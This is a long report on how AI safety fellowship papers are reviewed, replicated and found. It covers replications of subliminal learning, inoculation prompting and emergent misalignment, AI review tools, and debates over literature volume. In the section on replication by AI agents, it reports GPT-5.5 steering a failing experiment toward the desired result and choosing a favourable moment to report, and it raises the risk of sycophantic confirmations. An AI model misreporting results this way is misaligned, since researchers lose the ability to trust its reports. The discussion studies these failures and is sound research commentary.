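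The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, so an AI reviewer may approve a sound but pointless SAE variant. It could still help with the mistakes that Chanin's audit exposed. An AI can check whether a paper repeated its tests with different seeds or compared its method with a strong baseline, and a human can quickly confirm the result. Since July, TMLR has divided the work in a similar way by adding one AI review, which covers only soundness, to the usual human reviews of every submission.

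Dudík's experiment at ICML 2026 tested what happens when reviewers use AI. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in ways the policy forbade. The results therefore compare two policies that many reviewers broke, and are weaker evidence of how reviews with and without AI differ.

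AI can also help a conference's existing reviewers write better reviews. For ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested changes where it found vague comments or complaints already addressed in the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, and people who compared the two versions blind preferred the new one 89% of the time. However, the suggestions can't give reviewers knowledge of a subfield they have never worked in.

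Authors can also get AI feedback before they submit. When ICML offered a Google tool for this, 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments. These figures come from ICLR (2026), which offered the tool to its own authors in September. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer the survey, but this kind of check could be valuable for a fellow whose mentor has an hour a week.

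If a fellow has already fixed every problem that one model found, a reviewer's check with a similar model will find little, and the paper will look as if it had passed two separate checks when both miss the same problems. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they form their first opinion independently.

AI also adds to the number of papers that need review. *Mirror*, a fully automated journal, publishes interpretability research that language models carry out and write up. At other venues, people put their names to papers they may barely understand. TMLR was about to reject ten submissions without review when the editor Nihar Shah invited their authors to talk about the work. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it, Shah said in September. Ten papers already heading for rejection are weak evidence about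 the average submission, and fellows should do better because a mentor has been asking them such questions every week.

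## Who replicates the results

Reviewers rarely run a paper's experiments. In a replication, other people repeat the study, on the same or a changed setup, to see whether the result holds.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and extending

The easiest way to replicate a paper is to rerun its code. This shows whether the code produces the published numbers, and new random seeds show whether the first run was lucky. But a rerun repeats any bug in the code. A team that rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description is unlikely to make the same mistake, though if it gets a different answer, it may struggle to tell which version is wrong. Other teams test the claim on new models or data. If the claim fails there, the original result may still be correct but apply less widely than readers assumed.

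The costs below are rough guesses for the kind of paper that fellows write.

| | Success suggests | Failure may mean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | The numbers are not a fluke | A lucky first run, or missing files | Days |
| Rebuild from the paper | The result doesn't depend on a quirk of the code | A bug in either version, or a detail the paper left out | Weeks |
| Test on new models or data | The claim holds more widely | The claim is narrower than it looked | Weeks to months |

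Computing costs are usually a small obstacle to replication. At $3 per GPU-hour, repeating all the experiments that Kane and colleagues reported would cost about $1,600. A bigger obstacle is that models become unavailable. The main experiments on subliminal learning used OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which is no longer available, so outsiders can't rerun them.

### How much replication safety research needs

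Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety needs far more replication than the rest of machine learning. A researcher can show that a model can write good code just by having it do so, but showing that a training method prevents deception requires establishing that something will not happen, even in conditions that nobody tried, and a false reassurance could be catastrophic. Navaie therefore thinks that adversarial replication, in which a separate team assumes the result is wrong and tries to break it, "should be the default".

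The detailed proposal is more modest and would not require replication of exploratory work. For an ordinary empirical paper, researchers would only have to publish a plan, all their results and whatever others need to repeat the work. The proposal would require independent replication or adversarial testing for claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, and for claims used to justify releasing a model. Most SAE variants and narrow evaluations would not need either.

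Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 28%), and Navaie coded it alone. A more basic flaw is that a paper can't cite replications done after it was published. The original paper on subliminal learning would probably have scored zero, though several teams have since tested its claims. The pilot is therefore better evidence that authors rarely arrange a replication before they publish than that replications rarely happen.

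An editor of the Alignment Journal said in an online discussion of the journal's plans that it did not yet plan to publish replications of empirical work. The editor said that replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, depending on what one means by "replication", but granted that there was a strong argument for them in general.

The editor didn't explain the comparison, but there is an obvious case for it. A chemist who repeats an experiment uses new reagents and different equipment, either of which could change the result. A machine learning researcher can download the same code, data and model, and should get almost the same numbers. That is a good reason to put little effort into reruns, but not to skip tests on new models, because safety researchers usually want to know about AI models in general and have run their experiments on two or three. Replication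 may even be harder in machine learning than in chemistry when a company withdraws the only model on which somebody showed an effect.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which fellows in Anthropic's programme worked on, has had several independent checks. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) of the University of Zurich first reran the original code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. As in the owl experiment, each "student" copy of the model trained on numbers from a "teacher" copy told to love a particular animal. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

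The original finding replicated with ten animals and five training seeds for each, and the effect was slightly larger for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. The code needed little adaptation, so the team could spend most of its effort on new tests. Students whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for control students. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants named elephants less often than the controls did, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

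In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago tested what the effect depends on. The original experiments on open models used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The "rank" determines the add-on's size, and the original experiments used rank 8. The Chicago team varied the rank and the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

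| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt in training and testing | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| Empty system prompt in testing | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning strengthens and then weakens as the LoRA rank grows. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. But they also found that preferences for more animals could be transferred than the original paper had reported, because some preferences transfer best at ranks that nobody had tried.

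Each of these checks exposes a weakness in the other. The Zurich team used only rank 8, so Ministral's apparent immunity might not hold at other ranks. Van der Weijden and colleagues also reused one set of teacher answers for all five seeds of a trait. Nief and colleagues found that generating new answers changes the result much more than retraining the student does, so the Zurich error bars leave out what is probably the main source of variation. The Chicago title claims more than the experiments can support, because the experiments used small open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unknown whether the strong results on GPT-4.1 depend on LoRA.

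Other teams have found that Llama models barely respond to this kind of training, but the data can still carry a hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct the teacher's instruction approximately from the data alone, even when the student has hardly changed. A developer who trained one student on suspect data and saw no effect would be wrong to conclude that the data was safe for every model.

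### Inoculation prompting and emergent misalignment

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious evil assistant", and remove it when people use the model. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Two teams published papers on the idea in 2025. Wichers and colleagues wrote one, which Anthropic credits to its Fellows Program. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues wrote the other, *Inoculation Prompting*.

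In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, tested seven setups from the two papers. They suspected that any fixed phrase in the training data could have a similar effect, because a model may learn to show the behaviors it was taught only when it sees that phrase. In one setup, they trained a model on playful French answers and tried to keep the French but suppress the playfulness. Asking for a playful response during training suppressed both. When they reworded that request in thousands of ways, so that no phrase was fixed, most of the French came back and the playfulness increased only slightly.

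Riché and Warncke also tried irrelevant phrases, such as the fact that honey never spoils, which work like a placebo in a drug trial. These phrases suppressed some traits in five of the seven setups and strengthened them in a sixth, while the seventh was inconclusive. In six setups, the real inoculation prompts also weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep. They concluded that inoculation is a real effect but some experiments had made it look stronger than it is, by an amount they couldn't determine.

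One detail failed to replicate. Tan and colleagues had reported that an irrelevant prompt did not stop models trained on insecure code from becoming broadly misaligned. In Riché and Warncke's replication, one irrelevant prompt did reduce the misalignment, while the inoculation prompt describing general misalignment did not. But they used weaker models, a different test of misalignment and only one random seed per condition, so their result is far from a refutation.

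Two setups were harder to replicate, and both came from the fellows' paper. One trained models on arguments from an online debating forum. Wichers and colleagues had scored the untrained model's persuasiveness at about 0.08, but Riché and Warncke got about 0.32, so training that had made the original model more persuasive made theirs less so. They blamed small differences in prompting. Four of the five setups that went smoothly came from the paper by Tan and colleagues, which Riché and Warncke had co-written. Authors know details of their own experiments that they leave out of the paper, so the difficulties are weak evidence against the fellows' work. They more strongly suggest that replicating an experiment without the original team is harder than it looks.

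*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* has since tested the main result against placebo prompts in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebos, and strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. The remaining worry is that the trait may return if the original instruction does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data could lead them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, the rate was zero in ordinary use but 90% when the researchers put that prompt back.

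*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, the insecure-code finding that had a MATS fellow among its authors, but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. The same researchers then found that this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data and mostly disappeared when they evened out the lengths.

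Replications of all three findings reproduced the central effect but narrowed the claim. That is a respectable record, but it is weak evidence about the typical fellowship paper, because these are among the most famous results the programmes have produced. University researchers will replicate a surprising result without being paid. They are much less likely to volunteer to check an SAE variant with a small gain on one benchmark, even though Chanin's audit suggests that such gains are often noise.

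### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could extend replication to papers that no human would choose to replicate. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, trained to reproduce individual figures from well-known papers. Faraday gets a paper with one results figure blanked out, and has an hour and a seventh of an H200, a high-end GPU, to reproduce the figure. If the whole GPU costs $4 an hour, each attempt costs about 60 cents in GPU time, plus fees for the coding model that Faraday directs. Another AI model then scores the attempt from 0 to 1.

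Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences. These are win rates against rival agents, not the share of papers Faraday replicated, and the graded scores don't reduce to a single success rate. *ClaroAI-Bench* reports a success rate for computational biomedical papers, where an agent reproduced 20 of 33, or 61%. Scores were 2.9 times higher for papers with accessible data and code.

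The agent Faraday could not reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues were confident were sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence of a problem with the original paper. All the agents they tested did worse on more recent papers, and papers on language models were among the hardest, which makes agents less useful for checking fellows' work. Newer models will probably do better.

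False confirmations may be the more serious risk. In one task, agents had to show that a certain type of neural network could learn precise timing. When training failed, GPT-5.5 steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a favourable moment in training to report. Faraday solved the problem honestly, but its training rewards five things, including a figure that matches the original and evidence that supports the paper's claim. These rewards do little harm with famous papers, most of which are presumably right, but with a false result they would favour an agent that found a way to confirm it. Falck and colleagues accept that wider use would need agents that report honestly when a result doesn't replicate, and judges that recognise such cases.

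An unreliable agent could still be very useful for deciding which papers people should check. Suppose 176 of the fellowships' roughly 220 papers a year are sound and 44 are not, and an agent reproduces 70% of the sound results and wrongly confirms 20% of the unsound ones.

| | Agent reproduces the result | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 123 | 53 |
| Unsound papers | 9 | 35 |

Most of the 88 failures would be sound papers, so publishing them as a list of unsound work would be unfair to their authors. But experts could find 35 of the 44 unsound papers by checking only those 88, which would take two-fifths of the work of checking every paper. If the agent were sycophantic and confirmed 60% of the unsound results, 26 of them would be wrongly marked as confirmed. Anyone planning to rely on such an agent should first test it on papers known to be wrong.

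Cheap agents would let the field check more papers, but fewer than one might expect from the number of automated runs, because someone who knows the subject still has to examine each failure.

### Replication by cohorts

Fellows could do some of this work. SPAR already lists replications of safety papers and techniques among its examples of suitable projects. It expects applicants to have a technical background but not research experience, and replication suits them because someone else has chosen the question and often written the code. A SPAR team works 5 to 100 hours a week for three months, or about 65 to 1,300 hours in total. The low end should be enough to rerun well-documented code, and the high end to rebuild an experiment and run it on several new models.

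The number of projects isn't a serious obstacle either. If a fifth of the 220 fellowship papers made the kind of safety claim for which Navaie would require independent testing, the field would need 44 replications a year. SPAR offered about 130 projects in its latest spring round. At two rounds of that size a year, about one project in six would cover those replications.

The incentives to replicate are worse. A fellow who confirms a known result has a paper that sounds unoriginal, and one who fails to reproduce it has to persuade readers that a beginner's mistake wasn't the cause. Reporting even a sound negative result may feel risky if the original authors work at a company the fellow hopes to join. Replications are also hard to publish, and they are currently outside the Alignment Journal's scope. The Zurich team openly presented its work as a reproduction, but added new traits, a new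 task and a new model. Fellows who want a publication would be wise to add something new too.

Mentors have similar incentives. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group led three SPAR projects with 15 mentees in the first half of the year. The projects covered how models generalise beyond their training data, a benchmark for selective learning and ways to improve inoculation prompting. CLR expects publications from all three. These are reasonable projects, and some of the mentees probably reran earlier experiments, but CLR described none of the projects as a replication, even though it had just shown the value of checking inoculation prompting.

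A programme could avoid much of this by making replication the first step of a new project. A fellow who plans to improve a method could spend the first two weeks reproducing the result it builds on, then post a page with the code, the numbers and anything that didn't work. Many MATS teams already allow about that long for exploration. Fellows would find out if their starting point was unsound while they could still change projects. Anthropic, which doesn't require a paper, could count the page as a fellow's output without changing its rules. Fellows would take the work more seriously if mentors also mentioned it in reference letters.

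## Finding and building on good papers in a larger literature

Even if the field reviewed and replicated every paper, researchers would still have limited time to read them. A researcher who reads for four hours a week, at an hour per paper, gets through about 200 papers a year. That is a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 6% of the roughly 3,500 safety papers in the middle estimate for 2025. The researcher must choose what to read before knowing what is in it, and the easiest guide is a famous name or a high citation count.

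Researchers find some of the notable papers through social media. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. This is quick, but it probably favours authors who already have a following, and few first-time fellows have one.

### How volume could slow a field

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give two reasons why a large volume of papers might hold back new ideas. First, overloaded readers classify each paper by its relation to work they already know instead of judging it on its merits, so unfamiliar ideas get less attention and authors learn to present their work as an extension of something famous. Second, new ideas crowd each other out. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile, where a single grain can set off an avalanche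 across the whole pile if grains fall slowly, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none gets far.

They tested the theory on 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, in the 241 subjects of the Web of Science index. The table gives their estimates for a small field and a very large one.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
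|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that rank in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A paper scores as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it drew on.

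Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject had about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% at 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans interpret the shorter time papers take to reach the top as a bad sign. A paper in a large field becomes famous almost at once or not at all, whereas one in a small field can gain readers slowly as people come across it in reference lists.

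These measures are proxies, and some are weak. In a small field, two leading papers might get 10 and 12 citations in a year, and chance could easily reverse their order the next year. If they got 1,000 and 1,200, chance would almost never reverse it. The top 50 papers would therefore look more stable in a large field than in a small one, even if people read the same way in both. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that a similar measure of disruption rates AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as not disruptive.

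A field can make progress even if its most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans acknowledge that the same 1976 article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet few people would call that field stagnant. The article describes a method for measuring protein, which biologists can keep using to make new discoveries.

### Whether the pattern applies to AI safety

Fields tend to grow as they age, so age could explain some of the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25 per tenfold increase, so the controls remove more than half of the apparent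 effect of size.

It's also possible that small, new fields try many approaches until one works, and then grow because of it. If so, publishing fewer papers would not bring in more new ideas.

The estimate of 0.09 still allows a rough calculation. On the narrow definition, the safety literature grew about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, which would raise the correlation by about 0.11. Removing all 220 or so fellowship papers from a literature of 3,500 would lower it by about 0.003. If volume is slowing safety research, fellowship papers account for very little of the slowdown.

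Even that calculation extrapolates from data that end in 2014, before almost all of these safety papers existed. Few safety papers have had nine years to climb the citation rankings. The safety literature also has no clear boundary. Safety researchers read general machine learning papers too, and the fellowships' output is a tiny share of that larger field. By contrast, a subfield such as AI control has so few papers that a newcomer could read most of them. Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen in units smaller than the subjects they studied.

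AI may also be an unusual science. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes AI research as impressively fast and radically different from other fields in its methods. A blog post on Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls their hypothesis very plausible, except for tools that a small laboratory can test, such as deep learning. SAEs fit that exception well, since they spread within months. The exception would not cover a new theory of why an AI system might deceive its developers, because nobody can download a theory and quickly try it out.

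### The database of safety papers

There is much less direct evidence from safety research. The maker of the database of nearly 4,000 safety papers, a former quantitative trader who posts as Corm, complained in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the volume makes good work harder to find. Corm blamed the low quality of most papers mainly on academic incentives, because academics build reputations and get good jobs by publishing novel papers that others cite. Language models are so complex that researchers can find almost endless novel questions about them, whether or not the answers make AI safer.

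Corm describes fellowship work fairly favorably. As an example of useful material in little-known papers, Corm mentions that MATS fellows put much of the computing budget for some papers into high-quality datasets.

The low opinion of the papers is Corm's, not Claude's, and isn't based on a systematic rating. Claude scored each paper for novelty and applicability, but Corm advises readers not to give the scores much weight. The argument about incentives also applies to fellows, who need a paper to show employers. To test whether academics' papers are worse than fellows' papers, experts could rate papers from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If 45% of fellowship papers and 30% of university papers were substantial, it would take about 160 papers from each group to detect the difference reliably.

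### Rediscovered methods

Researchers who can't keep up with a literature may repeat work already in it. Natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers do this in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies a model's internal workings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give examples behind this complaint in *Mechanistic?*, and call the MATS fellowship a key point of entry for newcomers from outside machine learning.

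One example is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one input to another and see how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. In 2023, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that people were reinventing probing yet again. A commenter on *EIS V*, a post about blind spots in safety interpretability research, suspected that causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a model's behaviour, was also a reinvention, but had not looked closely.

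When researchers overlook earlier papers, the warnings they miss may matter more than the time they lose. By 2018, NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Eight years later, Chanin found that even an SAE with random weights scored respectably on sparse probing. Kantamneni and Engels learned to compare SAEs with strong baselines only through their own false starts, though they could have learned this from the older probing literature. If interpretability researchers had taken those older papers seriously in 2023, they might have been more sceptical of SAE scores from the start.

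Saphra and Wiegreffe rely mostly on social media posts, so they don't show how common rediscovery is. They also describe interpretability and NLP researchers missing each other's work. Until mid-2023, interpretability researchers published mostly on forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers didn't know they existed. Some of the new work went well beyond the old, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with much of interpretability's popularity.

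The separation between the two communities explains the gap better than volume does, because the gap opened while the interpretability literature was still small. A fellowship that halved its output would still produce rediscoveries if its fellows read only safety papers. NLP researchers could measure the problem by taking 50 recent interpretability papers by fellows, finding the closest earlier work for each, and checking whether the fellows cited it.

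### The dispute over dilution

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should grow much faster and can filter out weak work as it grows. He says funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high, and forums can moderate more strictly or change how much votes affect a post's visibility. As a last resort, funders could slow growth by making fewer grants. Kidd also thinks growth may not lower average quality, because most smart people don't yet work on AI safety.

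Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that such filters stop working. People the field turns away often feel they deserve its money and status, so they work against the filters. Every signal of quality then becomes less informative, as in a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. His other example was elite universities, which face pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate grades.

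Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and felt little pressure from rejected applicants. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and the acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% to 27%. Habryka was not persuaded, because a flood of applicants is what would put pressure on a selection process, and he thought the typical fellow had become weaker. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts guessed that quality had slipped a little but remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth.

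The two sides partly disagree about what quality is. Kidd cites coding tests, job placements and mentors' ratings, while Habryka wants people who understand why AI might be dangerous and which problems matter most. Kidd conceded that more mentors now look mainly for skill at carrying out research. Mentors' ratings could therefore rise even if the judgement Habryka cares about does not improve.

A filter can also get worse without anyone trying to cheat it. Suppose a field produces 100 strong papers a year, and its filter passes 80% of them and 10% of weak ones.

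| | Strong papers passed | Weak papers passed | Share of passed papers that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weak papers | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 400 weak papers | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 400 weak papers, whose authors learn to look strong and double their pass rate | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Kidd is right that a filter can limit the damage, because the results in the second row are much better than those with no filter. But if Habryka is right about how people respond to rejection, the third row applies, and a recommended paper is as likely to be weak as strong.

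Both of them mostly discuss filters on people, which do little to filter papers, because someone MATS rejects can still write a paper and post it. Researchers could test whether filters on papers are failing by comparing forum votes with experts' blind ratings a year later and checking whether the match has weakened since 2022. To assess the fellows themselves, MATS could look at how each long-serving mentor's ratings of fellows have changed, which would remove the effect of new mentors with different priorities. Kidd suggested a study following the results of several training programmes over time, which would be more convincing if outsiders ran it.

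### Who decides which ideas spread

In *The Median Researcher Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that typical researchers decide which ideas spread through a field, because they far outnumber the best researchers. If most people in a field understand statistics badly, flawed studies would circulate widely even if the best researchers saw the flaws. If he is right, a large intake of beginners could change which ideas become popular even if it produced few papers.

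Several people who replied thought influence is much less equal than this. One guessed that a small minority of researchers has most of it, and another thought the typical lab head matters more than the typical researcher. Others doubted that ignorance was the problem, since some psychology researchers knew their methods were shaky before the field's replication crisis but had little incentive to change them.

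Another objection to Wentworth's argument is that people can often recognise better work than they can produce. An average engineer copies the best engineers because their machines visibly work. This objection is strong for jailbreaks, which anyone can try on a model. It is much weaker for claims that a training method would keep a future system honest, and those are the kind of claims for which Wentworth's argument is most worrying.

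The history of SAEs fits the objectors' view better. Promising results from Anthropic in 2023 set off what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a flurry of follow-up work, and the leading teams later moved on. Both times, a few prominent groups seem to have led and others followed. Fellowships may strengthen this pattern, because mentors propose or approve most of the projects, so the median mentor probably shapes the literature more than the median fellow does.

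Chanin has argued against two SAE scores, TPP and SCR, and the response will be a good test of how much influence the leading groups have. If they drop the scores and everyone else soon follows, the leading groups have most of the influence. If the scores remain common for years after the leading groups drop them, that would support Wentworth's view.

### Tools for finding papers

Corm's database addresses the shortage of reading time. It is meant to compress each paper enough that an AI model given a particular problem can go through all the summaries and pick out the few papers worth reading in full. At 100 words per summary, a person would need more than 25 hours to read 4,000 of them, and a model would need minutes. Corm used the database to find datasets for another project, after ordinary search tools had done the job badly.

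The database favours established work because Corm found most of its papers through their citations of known safety papers. It could easily miss an original paper with unusual references, or an old NLP paper that a fellow is about to reinvent. Readers also noticed that it lacked two papers from Anthropic's interpretability team and had nothing from Distill, the online journal where mechanistic interpretability began. Corm has since made a first attempt at adding forum posts.

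Databases also need upkeep. The public copy of an older collection, the Alignment Research Dataset, is out of date, and its maintainer has said they were the main bottleneck. A programme with permanent staff could probably keep such a collection current more reliably than a volunteer.

AI search could make attention to papers even more unequal. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect Google Scholar already makes it harder for new ideas to break through, and worry that AI will do the same. A fellow who asks a model for the most important papers on a topic will probably get the famous ones. It would be more useful to describe a planned experiment and ask who has already done something similar, under any name and in any field.

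Surveys and reading lists save time because someone has already chosen what to include, but they also omit work that person overlooked. Guides shorter than Arb Research's survey leave more out. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular introductions to interpretability often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A fellow who read everything on such a list would miss the 2018 warnings about probing.

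The programmes could fix some of this by having fellows spend a day looking for the closest earlier work before they run any experiments. An AI model could search both the safety and the NLP literature, and a researcher from outside safety could look over the results. One day is less than 2% of a twelve-week programme, and it could save a fellow from spending the other 59 working days on a known result.

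Better search won't change what people choose to write. Chu and Evans warn that simply limiting the number of papers could push authors towards low-risk topics, and they would prefer institutions to reward fewer, deeper contributions. One MATS mentor has tried something similar by picking fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything an employer could easily assess.

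## Whether more papers bring more rare strong results

Defenders of the fellowships doubt that anyone can tell in advance which projects will be deep, which would make it hard to improve the literature by rewarding fewer, deeper papers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that if the field is short of good ideas, a "hits-based approach" seems ideal. This means backing many attempts and accepting that most will achieve little. Kidd expects growth to do more good overall even if it makes the average researcher weaker.

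The argument that more papers bring more rare strong results depends on value being heavy-tailed, so that a few papers account for a large share of it, and on those papers being hard to pick beforehand. It also depends on the extra papers being about as likely to succeed as the existing ones. If they are, doubling the number of papers roughly doubles the expected number of outstanding results, whatever the shape of the tail.

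### When scientists write their best papers

Some of the best evidence that highly cited papers are hard to predict comes from physics. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It counted each paper's citations ten years after publication and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek, for example, won a Nobel Prize for his first paper.

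Sinatra and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula:

citations = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the potential of a project, which is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. *Q* is the scientist's ability to make use of that potential, and it stays much the same throughout a career. The estimated variance is 0.93 for the logarithm of *p* and 0.21 for the logarithm of *Q*, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers and differences between scientists account for the other 18%.

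This random timing helps the defenders, because even an excellent scientist can't predict which of their papers will be cited most. But *Q* still strongly affects how many citations that paper gets. After 100 papers, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 can expect a best paper with about 30 citations, and one with a *Q* of 10 can expect 250. Writing twice as many papers would add about 7 citations to the low-*Q* scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-*Q* scientist's. Choosing people carefully therefore still matters. A scientist needs about 20 papers before the error in an estimate of *Q* falls below 10%, so estimating *Q* could work for many mentors but not for most fellows.

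*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) later found that a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as chance would predict. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, typically lasting about four years, in which they wrote better papers but no more of them than usual. Since a streak can start at any point in a career, the timing of the single best paper still looks random. A mentor with a recent hit may be more likely to produce another than their lifetime record suggests.

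In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics and found that their most-cited paper tended to come before they got tenure. For researchers outside the tenure system, the timing of the most-cited paper was random. After tenure, the academics took up newer and riskier topics but wrote fewer highly cited papers. The career pressure that critics blame for timid fellowship papers evidently doesn't prevent researchers from writing highly cited ones.

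Citations may be a poor measure of ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that *Q* might not exist, because similar differences between scientists could arise if people cite a few random papers and copy some of their references. Sinatra and colleagues also acknowledge that their data leave out young scientists who quit academia after a few papers, and many fellows may do the same.

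Evidence is mixed on whether people who write more papers produce more highly cited ones. *Quantity and/or Quality?* (Sandström and van den Besselaar, 2016) studied about 48,000 researchers in Sweden and found that in most fields, those who published more also had more top-cited papers. In computer science and mathematics, however, people with nine or more papers in four years averaged 0.14 top-cited papers, the same as people with five to eight. *How Many Is Too Many?* (Larivière and Costas, 2016) found that among researchers who started in the early 1980s, the most prolific had the highest share of papers in the top 1% by citations. Among those who started after 2008, in every broad field except the natural sciences, the share eventually fell as output rose. At the two security conferences covered by *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025), the researchers who wrote the most-cited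 papers had published only four, five and nine papers there.

These are reasons not to push a fellow to write three papers instead of one. They are weaker reasons not to admit more fellows, because new fellows bring new ideas as well as new papers.

### Whether only the best work matters

Adam Mastroianni, who writes the blog Experimental History, calls science a "strong-link problem", meaning that progress depends on the best work and bad work barely matters. Music is similar, because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Food safety, in contrast, is a weak-link problem, because one contaminated batch can kill. Mastroianni thinks peer review and large replication projects suit weak-link problems. He also thinks reviewers harm science by blocking strange ideas along with bad ones.

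Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023), a post about Mastroianni's essay, lists computer security as a weak-link problem. Parts of AI safety are similar. If a company releases a dangerous model because one paper overstated a safeguard, a brilliant paper on another subject won't undo the harm. A discovery like subliminal learning fits Mastroianni's description of a strong-link problem much better, since it adds something new and the field loses little if nine neighbouring projects fail.

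A reader who uses research at work replied to Mastroianni that science is also an "average-level" problem. Doctors who prescribe a common drug need the ordinary studies of it to be reasonably good. Narrow evaluations are often like this. An employer who chooses a model for its *HireWatch* score needs that score to be right, no matter how good the field's best evaluation is.

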